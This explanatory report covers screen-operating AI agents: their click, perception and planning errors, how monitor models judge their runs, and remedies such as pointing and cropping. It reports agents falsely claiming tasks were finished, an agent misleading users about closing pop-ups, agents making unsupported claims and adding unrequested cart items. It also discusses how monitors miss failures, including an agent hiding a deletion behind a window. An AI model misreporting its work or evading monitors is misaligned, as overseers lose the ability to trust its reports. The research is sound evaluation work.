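A screen agent that has to delete the file Contract from a list of nine files first reads the state of the program from a screenshot. It chooses a target, the delete icon in Contract's row, then locates the icon and outputs its coordinates. Finally, it checks in the next screenshot that Contract is gone.

Errors at different steps can lead to the same wrong action. An agent that deletes Diagram may have misunderstood the task, misread the flags or clicked one row too low. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) separated such cases by what the agent wrote before it acted. They count a grounding error only if the agent names the right target in its reasoning and then misses it with the click. If the agent intended something else, they attribute the failure to planning or to a misreading of the screen.

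The table sorts the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 316 desktop tasks from the OSWorld test. A task can appear in several rows.

| Category | Example | Share of tasks | Share with old screenshots added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure (planning) | Assumes that a failed action worked, or stops too early | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | Believes a dialog box is open when it isn't | 73.1% | 69.6% |
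| Hidden operation blindness | Doesn't open the menu that contains the command it needs | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Grounding error | Chooses the right menu item but clicks slightly beside it | 27.5% | 36.1% |

The last column comes from a run in which the model also received full screenshots from relevant earlier work. In that run it made fewer planning and reading errors but more errors of the other two kinds. This is some evidence that the categories reflect different problems, since a single underlying weakness would probably have made them all rise or fall together.

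On 50 web tasks, by contrast, grounding errors occurred in 70% and hidden operations caused trouble in only 8%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of web pages, where most controls are visible but many are small and close together. An AI judge assigned the labels. The figures are a poor guide to the error rate per click, because one bad click in a run of up to 50 steps was enough for a task to count as having a grounding error.

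### Scores for single clicks and for whole tasks

*ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, tests the locating step almost in isolation. A model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and is correct if the point it gives falls inside the target's box. The benchmark uses professional software on high-resolution displays because the targets there are smaller. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists programs such as Photoshop, Visual Studio Code and the chip-design program Quartus, and the targets include both icons and text.

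OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that score, the model misses about one target in 14 on a test made up of difficult targets. These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OSWorld-Verified measures whether an agent completes whole tasks. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, its 369 tasks run on a live Ubuntu desktop and involve files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings, and people complete 72.4% of them. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, the best score for a model working from the screen alone. An agent that could also run code reached 90.2%. In July 2025, the best single model scored 43.9%.

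Both leading scores come from single runs. The human figure appears to date from before July 2025, when the test's maintainers fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks, so people might do better on the current version. Even so, the leading models are now at least comparable to people on desktop tasks of this length.

The number of steps an agent is allowed has a large effect on how many tasks it completes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Some tasks need more than 15 steps, but part of the gain may come from the agent having time to repair its mistakes.

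Longer jobs remain hard. OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, gives partial credit and allows up to 500 steps. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. But Steel.dev, which tracks published results, notes that Fable 5.1's score falls to 41.7% under strict scoring, and that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for this run. Simular's agent Sai gets 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without. These agents do most of a long job correctly but still leave something wrong more than half the time.

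### Wrong clicks on working controls

An accuracy score doesn't measure where wrong clicks land. This matters because a click on the wrong button activates it, while a click on empty background usually does nothing. To study where clicks land, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConClick*, collected 161,640 clicks from ten open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models clicked on screenshots from five datasets, including ScreenSpot-Pro, and the researchers used a separate program to find the buttons, icons and other elements in each screenshot.

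Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element. Random clicks outside the target would have done so only about 23% to 39% of the time.

Most of these clicks weren't near misses. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around each target, three times its width and height. For every model on every dataset, the most common error was a click on an element outside that box. But the box is small for small targets. Around a 20-pixel icon, it extends only 20 pixels beyond each edge, so an icon two places along the toolbar lies outside it.

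The usual mistake therefore seems to be choosing the wrong element, rather than aiming badly at the right one. The analysis used only the position of each click, so it can't confirm which element a model intended. The ten models are also much weaker than the leading ones (Qwen3-VL-8B scores 54.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro), so the errors that remain in GPT-6 Astra may be of a different kind.

In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more models clicked the same wrong element. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because if ten models each picked one of 20 wrong elements at random, at least two would pick the same one about 93% of the time.

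The figures for larger groups are more convincing. In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five models got wrong, five or more models chose the same element. If ten models picked at random from 20 elements, that would happen in about one in 800 examples.

Several of the ten models descend from Alibaba's Qwen models, so shared training may explain part of the agreement. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some more, since models that all reject the official target are sometimes right. In other cases, the models probably agree on a wrong element because it looks like a good match for the instruction. Someone can also plant misleading elements on a screen, as Yang, Jin and colleagues showed in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026).

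### A second model as a check

A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose an agent picks the wrong element in 100 of 1,000 clicks. A second model receives the same screenshot and instruction and picks its own target, and the software clicks only if both models chose the same element.

A second model can check an agent's clicks by choosing an element itself, so that a click goes ahead only if both choose the same one. If the agent makes 1,000 clicks and 100 are wrong, the check's value depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. If the second model is also wrong 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the agent's and spread evenly over 20 wrong elements, about 0.5 wrong clicks get through on average. If it instead repeats the agent's choice in 30% of the cases where the agent is wrong, 30 wrong clicks get through, which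 is 60 times as many.

The 30% figure is invented. The *ConClick* results can't supply the real one because they describe groups of models, not pairs. Using the same model twice is probably worse, since *From Seeing to Reporting* found that a second call repeated most of a model's click errors.

When a second model checks an agent's work, users are least likely to question the errors it misses, because two models agreed on them. A second model is most useful when it fails on different screens from the agent. Developers can measure this only by testing both models on the same screens, because separate accuracy scores don't show how much the errors overlap.

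### Misclicks that pile up

A wrong click does less damage if the agent notices it. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software that materials scientists use. On the 100 tasks that required operating desktop programs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fully succeeded 25% of the time, and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8 did so 24% of the time.

Wu and colleagues then read through runs by the ByteDance model and found at least one grounding error in about 30% of the desktop runs they inspected. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs and never recovered in the other half.

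One run shows how small errors can accumulate. The agent had to arrange two spectra side by side in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray spectra. By step 20 it had loaded one of them. Avantage has several toolbars with similar icons, and the agent kept clicking the wrong ones, each of which opened another data grid. One unwanted grid is easy to close, but each new one made the screen more crowded and the next choice harder. By step 40 there were 19, and the agent used up its 50 steps without ever selecting both spectra.

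Grounding errors that the agent didn't repair affected about 15% of the inspected runs. The model failed 76% of the desktop tasks, so if the inspected runs were typical, these errors explain at most about a fifth of its failures.

Agents also often failed because they stopped too early. In one run, the agent had to import a spectrum and display it as a stacked graph. After six steps, it noticed that the "Display Modes" tab was highlighted and declared the task finished. The program highlights that tab by default, and the agent had imported nothing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had finished a desktop task, the task was incomplete 35% of the time on average. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the figure was 79%.

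The models also lacked knowledge of the software. When Wu and colleagues removed the instructions on how each program works, the ByteDance model's success rate in JADE, a program for X-ray diffraction, fell from 25% to 5%. Each program had only 20 tasks, so this was a drop from five successes to one. JADE opens with a dialog box that accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its own data there gets stuck even if it perceives the screen accurately.

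### False or outdated screenshots

A model depends on other software to show it the screen and carry out its clicks. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied failures of that software and confirmed 335 of them in 40 open-source applications that let a language model operate web pages, desktops or phones.

In 88 of the failures, or 26.3%, the tools that capture and interpret the screen gave the model evidence that was missing, wrong or out of date. These are not errors of the model's vision, and a model that read every pixel correctly would have failed too. (Some of the tools are themselves programs that detect buttons or read text, so in a few cases another program may have misread the screen.)

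An outdated screenshot could easily cause harm in the list of nine files. After the agent deletes Contract, Guidelines moves up from row 7 to row 6. If the tool then supplies the old screenshot, the agent correctly finds Guidelines in row 7, clicks accurately and deletes Handbook, which is now in that row. Anyone who looked only at the final click would probably blame the model's vision. A monitor given the same old screenshot would not detect the error.

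A click can also fail when the model chooses the right coordinates. In UI-TARS-desktop, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked on the send button, but the agent's own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so WhatsApp never sent the message.

In another 55.5% of the failures, the application went ahead with a step that was invalid or making no progress. In the remaining 18.2%, it passed on a status report that no longer matched the screen. The most worrying failures, which span these causes, are the 119 cases (more than a third) in which the application did the wrong thing without crashing or raising an error.

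The 26.3% is a share of screen agents' failures in the software layer, not of all their failures. Shao and colleagues began with 99 failures from bug reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes. Their percentages therefore show which defects are widespread in the code, not how often a user would encounter them.

### Spatial puzzles on a screen

The best models still struggle with puzzles that require both seeing and acting. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 such puzzles in the style of the tests that websites use to keep out bots. In one, the player moves a sofa around the corner of a corridor. In another, the player turns the tiles of a photograph until it is upright. Agents see screenshots, act by clicking and dragging, and have up to 50 steps. Software had already solved every puzzle with the same kinds of mouse action, so failures are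 unlikely to be due to a broken tool.

Each puzzle comes in three versions. The table shows how often people and four of the models solved a single version, and how often they solved all three.

| | Single versions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 22.4% |

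Three people took part, and each played one version of every puzzle, so the human figure of 84.8% for all three versions is the share of puzzles that all three people solved, not a measure of one person's consistency. It is close to the 83% expected if their errors were independent ($0.941^3$). GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of 58.4% of the puzzles, compared with the 41% expected if its errors were independent, so its errors cluster on particular puzzles, as they do in *Humanity's First Exam*.

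The models ran at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of the puzzles in one version, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Ding and colleagues examined 380 failures of the three strongest models and classified each by the earliest error that decided the outcome. In 57.1% of them, the model misread the screenshot. In 35.5%, it read the scene correctly but reasoned badly, for example by predicting the wrong result of folding a paper shape. In the other 7.4%, it skipped a moment that contained an important clue. None of the failures came from a click in the wrong place.

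Depth caused 152 failures, far more than any other single cause. When asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, a model put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. Dan's CueClash scenes produced the same kind of error.

Misreadings caused 48 of the 63 failures even on the puzzles where the model received a new screenshot after every move. A model that relies on the same visual perception to do a task and to check it can make the same mistake twice. One model, for example, tried to straighten a crooked photograph, inspected it, judged it level and submitted it while it was still 3 degrees off.

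The written reasoning of three open models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8, suggests how this happens. Across 293 failed attempts, the models questioned the wrong belief behind the failure at least once in 89.4% of cases, but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 74% of the attempts, they supported the belief with a detail that wasn't in the screenshot. For instance, Qwen3.8-Max twice reported an open path through a maze where the picture showed an unbroken wall.

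These numbers overstate how often the models persist in a misreading, because the sample contains only failed attempts. It excludes those in which a model caught a misreading in time to solve the puzzle.

### The link to counting, relations and binding

Little of this evidence ties screen failures directly to counting or feature binding. Ding and colleagues put overlooked, miscounted and confused objects into one category, which accounts for 36 of the 380 failures and only 2 of GPT-6 Astra's 97. Spatial judgments, mostly of depth, matter far more in these puzzles. Depth rarely matters in a file list or a spreadsheet, so the puzzles don't show that the same models would misread ordinary software as often.

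The clicks on wrong elements in *ConClick* are more suggestive of binding errors. An agent that reads the name in one row and clicks the icon in another has made something like a binding error, and similar icons share many features. But an agent that misunderstands the instruction can make the same click. Choi and colleagues' category of misread screens is equally broad, covering errors from imagining a dialog box to mistaking the sort order.

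*GUI-Primitives* is still the most direct evidence on spatial relations on a flat screen. In it, most models found the element to the left of another more reliably than the one to the right. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of feature binding on real software. Such a test would vary how many similar rows or icons a screen contains and how many features they share, as Campbell and colleagues did with coloured letters. If wrong clicks increased with the number of shared features, binding errors would be a likely cause.

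### Which errors an agent can undo

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". An agent that is supposed to review the invoice but clicks "Pay now" may start a payment, and clicking the correct button afterwards won't reverse it. Nor would a later correct click undo sending a confidential message to the wrong person or permanently deleting a file.

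Most wrong clicks are probably less serious. An agent can close a menu it opened by accident, and it can undo typing a formula into the wrong column if it notices the mistake. Deleting a file falls in between, because the user can restore Diagram only if the program with the nine files keeps a list of recently deleted ones.

We don't know how often screen agents make irreversible errors. The models in *ConClick* clicked on still images, so their wrong clicks had no effect. The agent in *MatToolBench* recovered in half of the runs where it made grounding errors, but many of its misclicks only opened a window, so this result is weak evidence about errors involving payments.

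A reversible error can also become permanent if nobody notices it in time. This makes early stopping and silent software failures more dangerous than they look. If an agent wrongly reports success, the user has no reason to open the list of deleted files before the program empties it.

Checking the next screenshot is enough for errors that the agent can undo, but other errors have to be caught before the click. OpenAI has tested a reviewer that can refuse an agent's actions, using computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The reviewer reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score for bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. OpenAI doesn't break these outcomes down by cause, so we can't tell from the test whether the reviewer would catch an agent that had mistaken one button for another.

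## Can a model tell from screenshots what another agent did?

The better monitors of 2026 can usually tell from screenshots what another agent did. They approve roughly 1% to 8% of the runs that people marked as failed, but they also reject between 15% and 32% of the successful ones. Monitors agree with people far more often when a model first describes each screenshot in writing than when they judge a long run directly from the images. Most of the studies used models from 2025 and early 2026 as monitors, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

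### What a monitor receives

A monitor needs the user's task and some record of the run. The simplest record is the final screenshot. In the nine-file example, it shows whether the right seven files remain, but not that the agent changed one of them during the run. A monitor that receives every screenshot could notice the change, but it has to find the one relevant image among dozens. A third option adds the action log, which lists the agent's clicks and keystrokes and often includes its notes on what it was trying to do.

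*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier monitors for web tasks. The WebVoyager monitor receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no action log. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and adds the full action log, but leaves out the final answer because an agent may claim something that didn't happen.

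The notes in an action log have the same weakness. The software records the clicks, but the agent writes the notes. An agent that means to delete Contract but deletes Diagram by mistake will probably write that it deleted Contract.

### Cohen's kappa

To test a monitor, researchers have people label a sample of runs and compare the labels with the monitor's verdicts. The share of runs on which they agree can be misleading when most runs end the same way. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, a monitor that approves everything agrees with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

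$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the monitor and the people each approved runs at their current rates but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the monitor that approves everything, because its $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.80.

A high kappa doesn't guarantee a low false-pass rate. The file-task monitor that approved all 80 good runs and 5 of the 20 failed ones has a false-pass rate of 25%. Its $p_e$ is $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.71$, so its kappa is $(0.95 - 0.71)/0.29$, or about 0.83, which is almost perfect agreement by a common convention.

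In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same 128 runs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out tasks on a simulated iPhone. The judges received the screenshots, the actions and the agent's final answer. People passed 52 of the runs and failed 76.

| Judge | Kappa | Failed runs approved | Good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 3 (4%) | 10 (19%) |
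| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 6 (8%) | 8 (15%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 5 (7%) | 12 (23%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 3 (4%) | 16 (31%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 7 (9%) | 13 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 1 (1%) | 27 (52%) |

(Jang and colleagues give the error counts for the two GPT-5.4 models. The others follow from the kappas and approval rates. One table in the paper puts the share of runs that people passed at 35.2%, or 45 runs, which doesn't fit the other figures.)

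GPT-5.4 has the lowest kappa but approved the fewest failed runs. It was so strict that it also rejected more than half of the successful ones. Kappa gives both kinds of error similar weight, so it is a poor guide for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false passes. However, the judges differ by only a few false passes, and their ranking could easily change with another sample.

Kappa can also change with the agent. GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by an agent using the same model and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that a monitor needs retesting when the agent changes.

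### Pictures that made a judge worse

An early result suggested that images could make a monitor's judgments worse. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, October 2025), GPT-4o judged which of two agents had done better on the same web task, or whether they had tied. When it received only the text log, it agreed 79% of the time with the person who had submitted the task. Adding moving images of the browser lowered agreement to 68%. With the images alone, agreement fell to 48%, although GPT-4o reported more confidence in its answers.

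The sample had only 25 tasks, so the difference between 79% and 68% amounts to two or three comparisons. When a new group of people judged the same pairs, its majority matched the original choice only 63% of the time, mostly because people disagreed about ties. Choosing the better of two runs is also a different task from deciding whether one run succeeded.

A text log can make judging easier because the agent has already described what happened, but the description may be false. Anupam and colleagues found that an agent based on DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, consistently misled users about whether it had closed pop-up banners. A monitor that reads only the log is unlikely to detect this.

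### Writing down the evidence first

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a more reliable way to use screenshots. They tested six agents on 220 tasks on real websites, 150 in Korean and 70 in English. One task was to find a pair of Nike Dunk sneakers on eBay with an authenticity badge visible in the listing. For each task, people listed the facts an agent had to see before it could give a well-founded answer.

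The monitor must decide whether the answer completes the task, whether the screenshots contain the required facts, and whether they support the answer's main claims. The last two questions matter because an agent can give a plausible answer without looking up the facts. One agent waited on Coursera's home page and recommended a data-analytics certificate as suitable for beginners, which may have been good advice, but it hadn't opened any course to check.

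Such answers were common. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, appeared to succeed in 83.2% of its runs, but it had both seen the required facts and claimed only what it saw in just 48.6%. A monitor that judged only the final answer would miss the difference.

The monitor works in three steps:

1. It writes down the text visible in each screenshot, along with icons, badges, photographs, colours and selected buttons. For each visual detail, it also records the position and any text nearby. It must not judge the run yet.
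2. It matches each claim in the agent's answer, and each required fact, with entries in this written record.
3. It checks whether the matching entries really support the claim or establish the fact.

After the first step, the monitor works only from text. Nam and colleagues compared this method with three that used the images directly, keeping the runs and the judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the same. The table shows how often the judge chose the same label as people did, out of four possible labels.

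| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence written down first | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with previously extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The three-step method agreed with people on 91% of the 126 runs in the comparison, with a kappa of 0.86. Two smaller judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, reached 88% and 92% with the same method.

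The same model read the screenshots in every row of the table, so an inability to read a screen can't explain the gap. Nam and colleagues point out that a model receives less detail when given all the images at once and loses track of the whole run when given a few at a time. Qwen3.5-27B likewise compared the coloured blocks far better from its own written counts than from the pictures.

### What the written record leaves out

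If the first step omits a detail, the later steps can't recover it. In one run, an agent recommended a table from a furniture site and described its round top and slim legs. The product photo showed both, but the written record didn't mention them. The run was a full success, but none of the three judge models rated it as one.

Omissions can also make judges disagree. An agent looking for a family-friendly recreation area had seen the right photos, but people found no support for its claim that they showed a child playing in the sand. Qwen accepted the claim. The other two judges' records contained only text from the page, so they concluded that the agent hadn't seen the required evidence.

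Agreement was lowest on tasks that depended on such visual details. Qwen agreed with people on 86% of these runs, compared with 95% where the agent had to connect the user's words to the website's terms and 93% where it had to infer unstated needs. Each group had 42 runs, so the gap is three or four runs.

Some disagreements did not involve vision. In one case, an agent correctly reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warning, based on the site's search results. Qwen and Gemini rejected the run because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page, while a person and the GPT judge accepted the search results.

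Three people also reviewed all 27 Gemini runs that Qwen had flagged as having an apparently successful answer without the required evidence. They unanimously confirmed 25. This suggests that Qwen's flags are usually right, but it doesn't show how many such runs Qwen misses.

In the nine-file example, a written record would let the monitor count names in a text instead of rows in a screenshot, which is easier. If the double click leaves six files and the monitor lists six names, it should notice that one is missing. But remembered counts could also lead it to write down a seventh row that isn't there. If it writes Contract's red flag next to Budget, it will treat that binding error as fact in later steps.

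### A monitor designed to catch false claims

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft made different changes. Their monitor, the Universal Verifier, writes success criteria from the task before it sees the run. In earlier versions, a single model call wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to fit them to what the agent had done.

The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines only the few most relevant to each. This keeps early evidence available without putting every image into one request. However, it requires many model calls, about 65 for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

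To catch false claims, the verifier scores the run once from the actions alone and again with the screenshots. Where the two conflict, it goes by the screenshots. In one case, an agent reported that a model improved a caption-quality score by 6.2%, although the page the agent had visited gave 2.8%. A separate check looks for actions the user didn't ask for. It caught an agent that put a car part in the shopping cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times.

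The verifier also evaluates outcome and process separately. The outcome is whether the user got what they asked for. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for its work. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page fails on outcome but can still get a full process score.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators working for Browserbase labelled 106. The table shows the verifier's errors in judging outcomes.

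| Monitor | Microsoft set: failed runs approved | Microsoft set: good runs rejected | Browserbase set: failed runs approved | Browserbase set: good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

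Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design rather than the model, but the newer model accounts for most of the drop in false passes on the Microsoft set. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut WebVoyager's false-pass rate from 45% to 10%, and the new design cut it further to 1%. However, the newer model also made WebVoyager reject many more good runs, which the Universal Verifier largely avoided on this set.

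The 8% is probably a better guide than the 1%, because the main developer refined the verifier by testing it repeatedly on the Microsoft set. Even 8% can be a problem if the agent usually fails. The error rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The verifier approved about 12 of those and 7 of the failures, so more than a third of its approvals were wrong.

When judging process, the verifier approved 4% of the failed runs in the Microsoft set and 20% in the Browserbase set. Its kappa was lower on process than on outcome in both sets, at 0.59 against 0.64 for Microsoft and 0.43 against 0.58 for Browserbase. Pairs of Browserbase annotators also agreed less on process, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.45, than on outcome, with 0.53 to 0.57. Some of the verifier's apparent errors are therefore differences of opinion about how well an agent worked.

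The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, before and after reading the verifier's reasons. On outcome, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39 before they read the reasons and 0.63 afterwards. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but its agreement was well below that level before the annotators read its reasons.

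The annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgments, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 even though the results showed a cheaper one. The verifier may have persuaded annotators in less clear cases, but the screenshot shows that this approval was wrong. People also miss failures, so a false-pass rate based on their labels leaves out any failure that both they and the monitor missed.

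### Hidden screens and single screenshots

Screenshots don't always show what an agent did. In *WindowsWorld*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks that mostly involve several Windows programs. They had Qwen3-VL-Plus judge 100 tasks, including 518 intermediate goals such as having a file open. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.87 on the intermediate goals and 0.83 on the final result.

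The remaining disagreements came mainly from hidden or ambiguous screen states rather than faulty logic. The judge wrongly approved steps when the action history suggested success but another window covered the result. It wrongly rejected steps when the agent had briefly reached the right state and then minimised or switched the window. Li and colleagues don't say how common each error was. Better vision wouldn't reveal a result hidden behind another window, and the judge could answer only yes or no, so it couldn't report that the screenshots were insufficient.

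Judging each screenshot separately also leads to errors. Jang and colleagues tested a judge that saw one step at a time and counted a criterion as met if any step appeared to meet it. Its agreement with people on whole tasks (kappa) was 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the judge that saw the entire run. People found about a third of the 1,094 criteria unmet. The step-by-step judge wrongly credited 188 of these, or roughly half, while the whole-run judge wrongly credited 79, or about a fifth.

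The rule makes such a judge lenient. If the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion on 1% of screenshots, and the errors are independent, it will do so at least once in 29% of runs with 34 steps. The rule also ignores later changes. In the nine-file example, a screenshot taken just after the two correct deletions would satisfy the rule even if the agent then deleted a third file.

The monitor in *EVIDENT* also describes screenshots first, but it judges the run only once it has the complete record. Examining screenshots separately therefore seems to work well for collecting evidence but badly for judging success.

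### A thousand runs

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating how often a strict judge would approve failed runs. The test, developed at Apple, has agents read pictures from a simulated user and act on them through software commands. Three experts labelled 100 runs, failing 56 and passing 44 by majority vote. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the strictest of three candidate judges, approved 2 of the 56 failed runs. The published agreement and approval rates imply that it also rejected 12 of the 44 good runs.

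Suppose this judge checks 1,000 runs, of which 100 failed. At the same error rates, it would approve about 4 of the failures, while a more lenient judge with an 18% false-pass rate would approve 18. The strict judge would also reject about 245 of the 900 successful runs, so a person reviewing its rejections would have to check about 341 runs to find 96 real failures.

Two errors in 56 are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the false-pass rate runs from less than 1% to about 12%, so the strict judge might approve 12 of the 100 failures. The errors may also cluster, in which case the judge could approve nearly every failure of one kind.

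The judge also had an easier task than a screenshot monitor. According to Ma and colleagues, it read the conversation, the commands and their results. Each scenario has a written goal that explains what the pictures refer to, so the judge probably didn't have to read the pictures itself.

A screenshot monitor would have no such help. Many failures start when the agent misreads a picture. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 132 tasks, and in 70 of them (53%) it followed the right steps but used wrong information, most often because it had misidentified an object or misread small text. To catch such a failure, a monitor has to correctly read a picture that the agent misread, and models often make the same errors as each other.

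Misreadings also make up a larger share of failures in stronger agents. For Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model in the test, 51% of failures came from not being able to do the main task at all, compared with 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. As agents improve, a larger share of the failures that monitors have to catch may depend on vision. These percentages are approximate because Ma and colleagues inferred the causes from the judge's scores.

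### How much depends on vision?

No study here measures how often a monitor approves a failed run because it miscounted, confused left and right or attached a feature to the wrong object. *iOSWorld* comes closest, because it breaks down the judge's results by type of criterion. The judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but it disagreed with people on 14% of the 158 criteria that involved identifying or verifying something. Perception could explain part of that difference, but people also have more room to disagree about such criteria.

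People also make perceptual errors. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that human annotators on an older test had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen one with a phone screenshot. A developer who tested a monitor against those labels would score it as wrong if it correctly marked this run as a failure.

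Researchers could test a monitor directly by taking the final screenshots of successful runs and making one change to each, such as removing a row to test counting, swapping two flags to test binding, or moving a file to another list to test spatial relations. For each type of change, the share of altered screenshots that the monitor still approved would be its false-pass rate. Repeating the test with the written record in place of the screenshots would show whether the errors arose in reading the screen or in judging the result.

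These false-pass rates also come mostly from agents that tried to do the task and failed, not from agents that tried to hide what they did. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't see the banners, so its false reports about them don't show an intention to deceive. An agent trying to hide a deletion could leave a window over the list, and the judge in *WindowsWorld* made mistakes even when that happened by accident.

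## Which remedies reduce these errors, and by how much?

Among models from 2026, the largest gains come from letting the model enlarge part of the picture. With a cropping tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on questions about tiny details rose from 16% to 56%. Pointing to each object before counting also works well in models trained to do it, but it usually makes other models worse at counting. To reduce wrong clicks, software can hold back a click when the model seems unsure, or read a program's controls directly instead of relying on pixels.

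### Pointing before answering

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested pointing, in which a model writes down the coordinates of each object before it answers. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same drawings. One learned to answer immediately, and the other learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

The drawings used to train counting had at most ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the version that answered immediately dropped to 0% accuracy, while the pointing version still counted well. Pointing also helped with larger numbers of objects in photographs, but there both versions struggled even with numbers they had trained on.

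In a search test, both versions were trained on pictures with exactly one target and then tested on pictures with up to 50. Only the pointing version kept its accuracy, even though more targets should make the task easier. The comparison somewhat favours pointing, because that version stops at the first target it finds and so handles a picture with ten targets much as it handles a picture with one.

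The coordinates seem to reflect a real search. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo-7B, an open model that could already point, and found that it attended to one object at a time as it wrote. When they replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) trained models on drawings of one to nine identical shapes, then tested them on drawings of 10 to 18. The table gives the share of exact answers. For the last column, software counted the points listed in each answer and ignored the total given there.

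| Model | Before training: direct | Before training: pointing | After training: direct | After training: pointing | After training: software counts the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 21% | 3% | 31% | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23% | 14% | 32% | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 19% | 9% | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 47% | 24% | 46% | 97% | 98% |

Before training, pointing lowered every model's accuracy. After training, the smallest model listed the right number of points 80% of the time but stated the right total only 19% of the time. A developer who uses pointing should therefore use ordinary code to count the points.

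The gains were smaller on photographs with no more objects than the models had trained on. There, pointing gave 76% to 82% exact answers and direct counting 69% to 75%. (In another study, retraining only a model's output layer removed about a tenth of its errors on photographs.)

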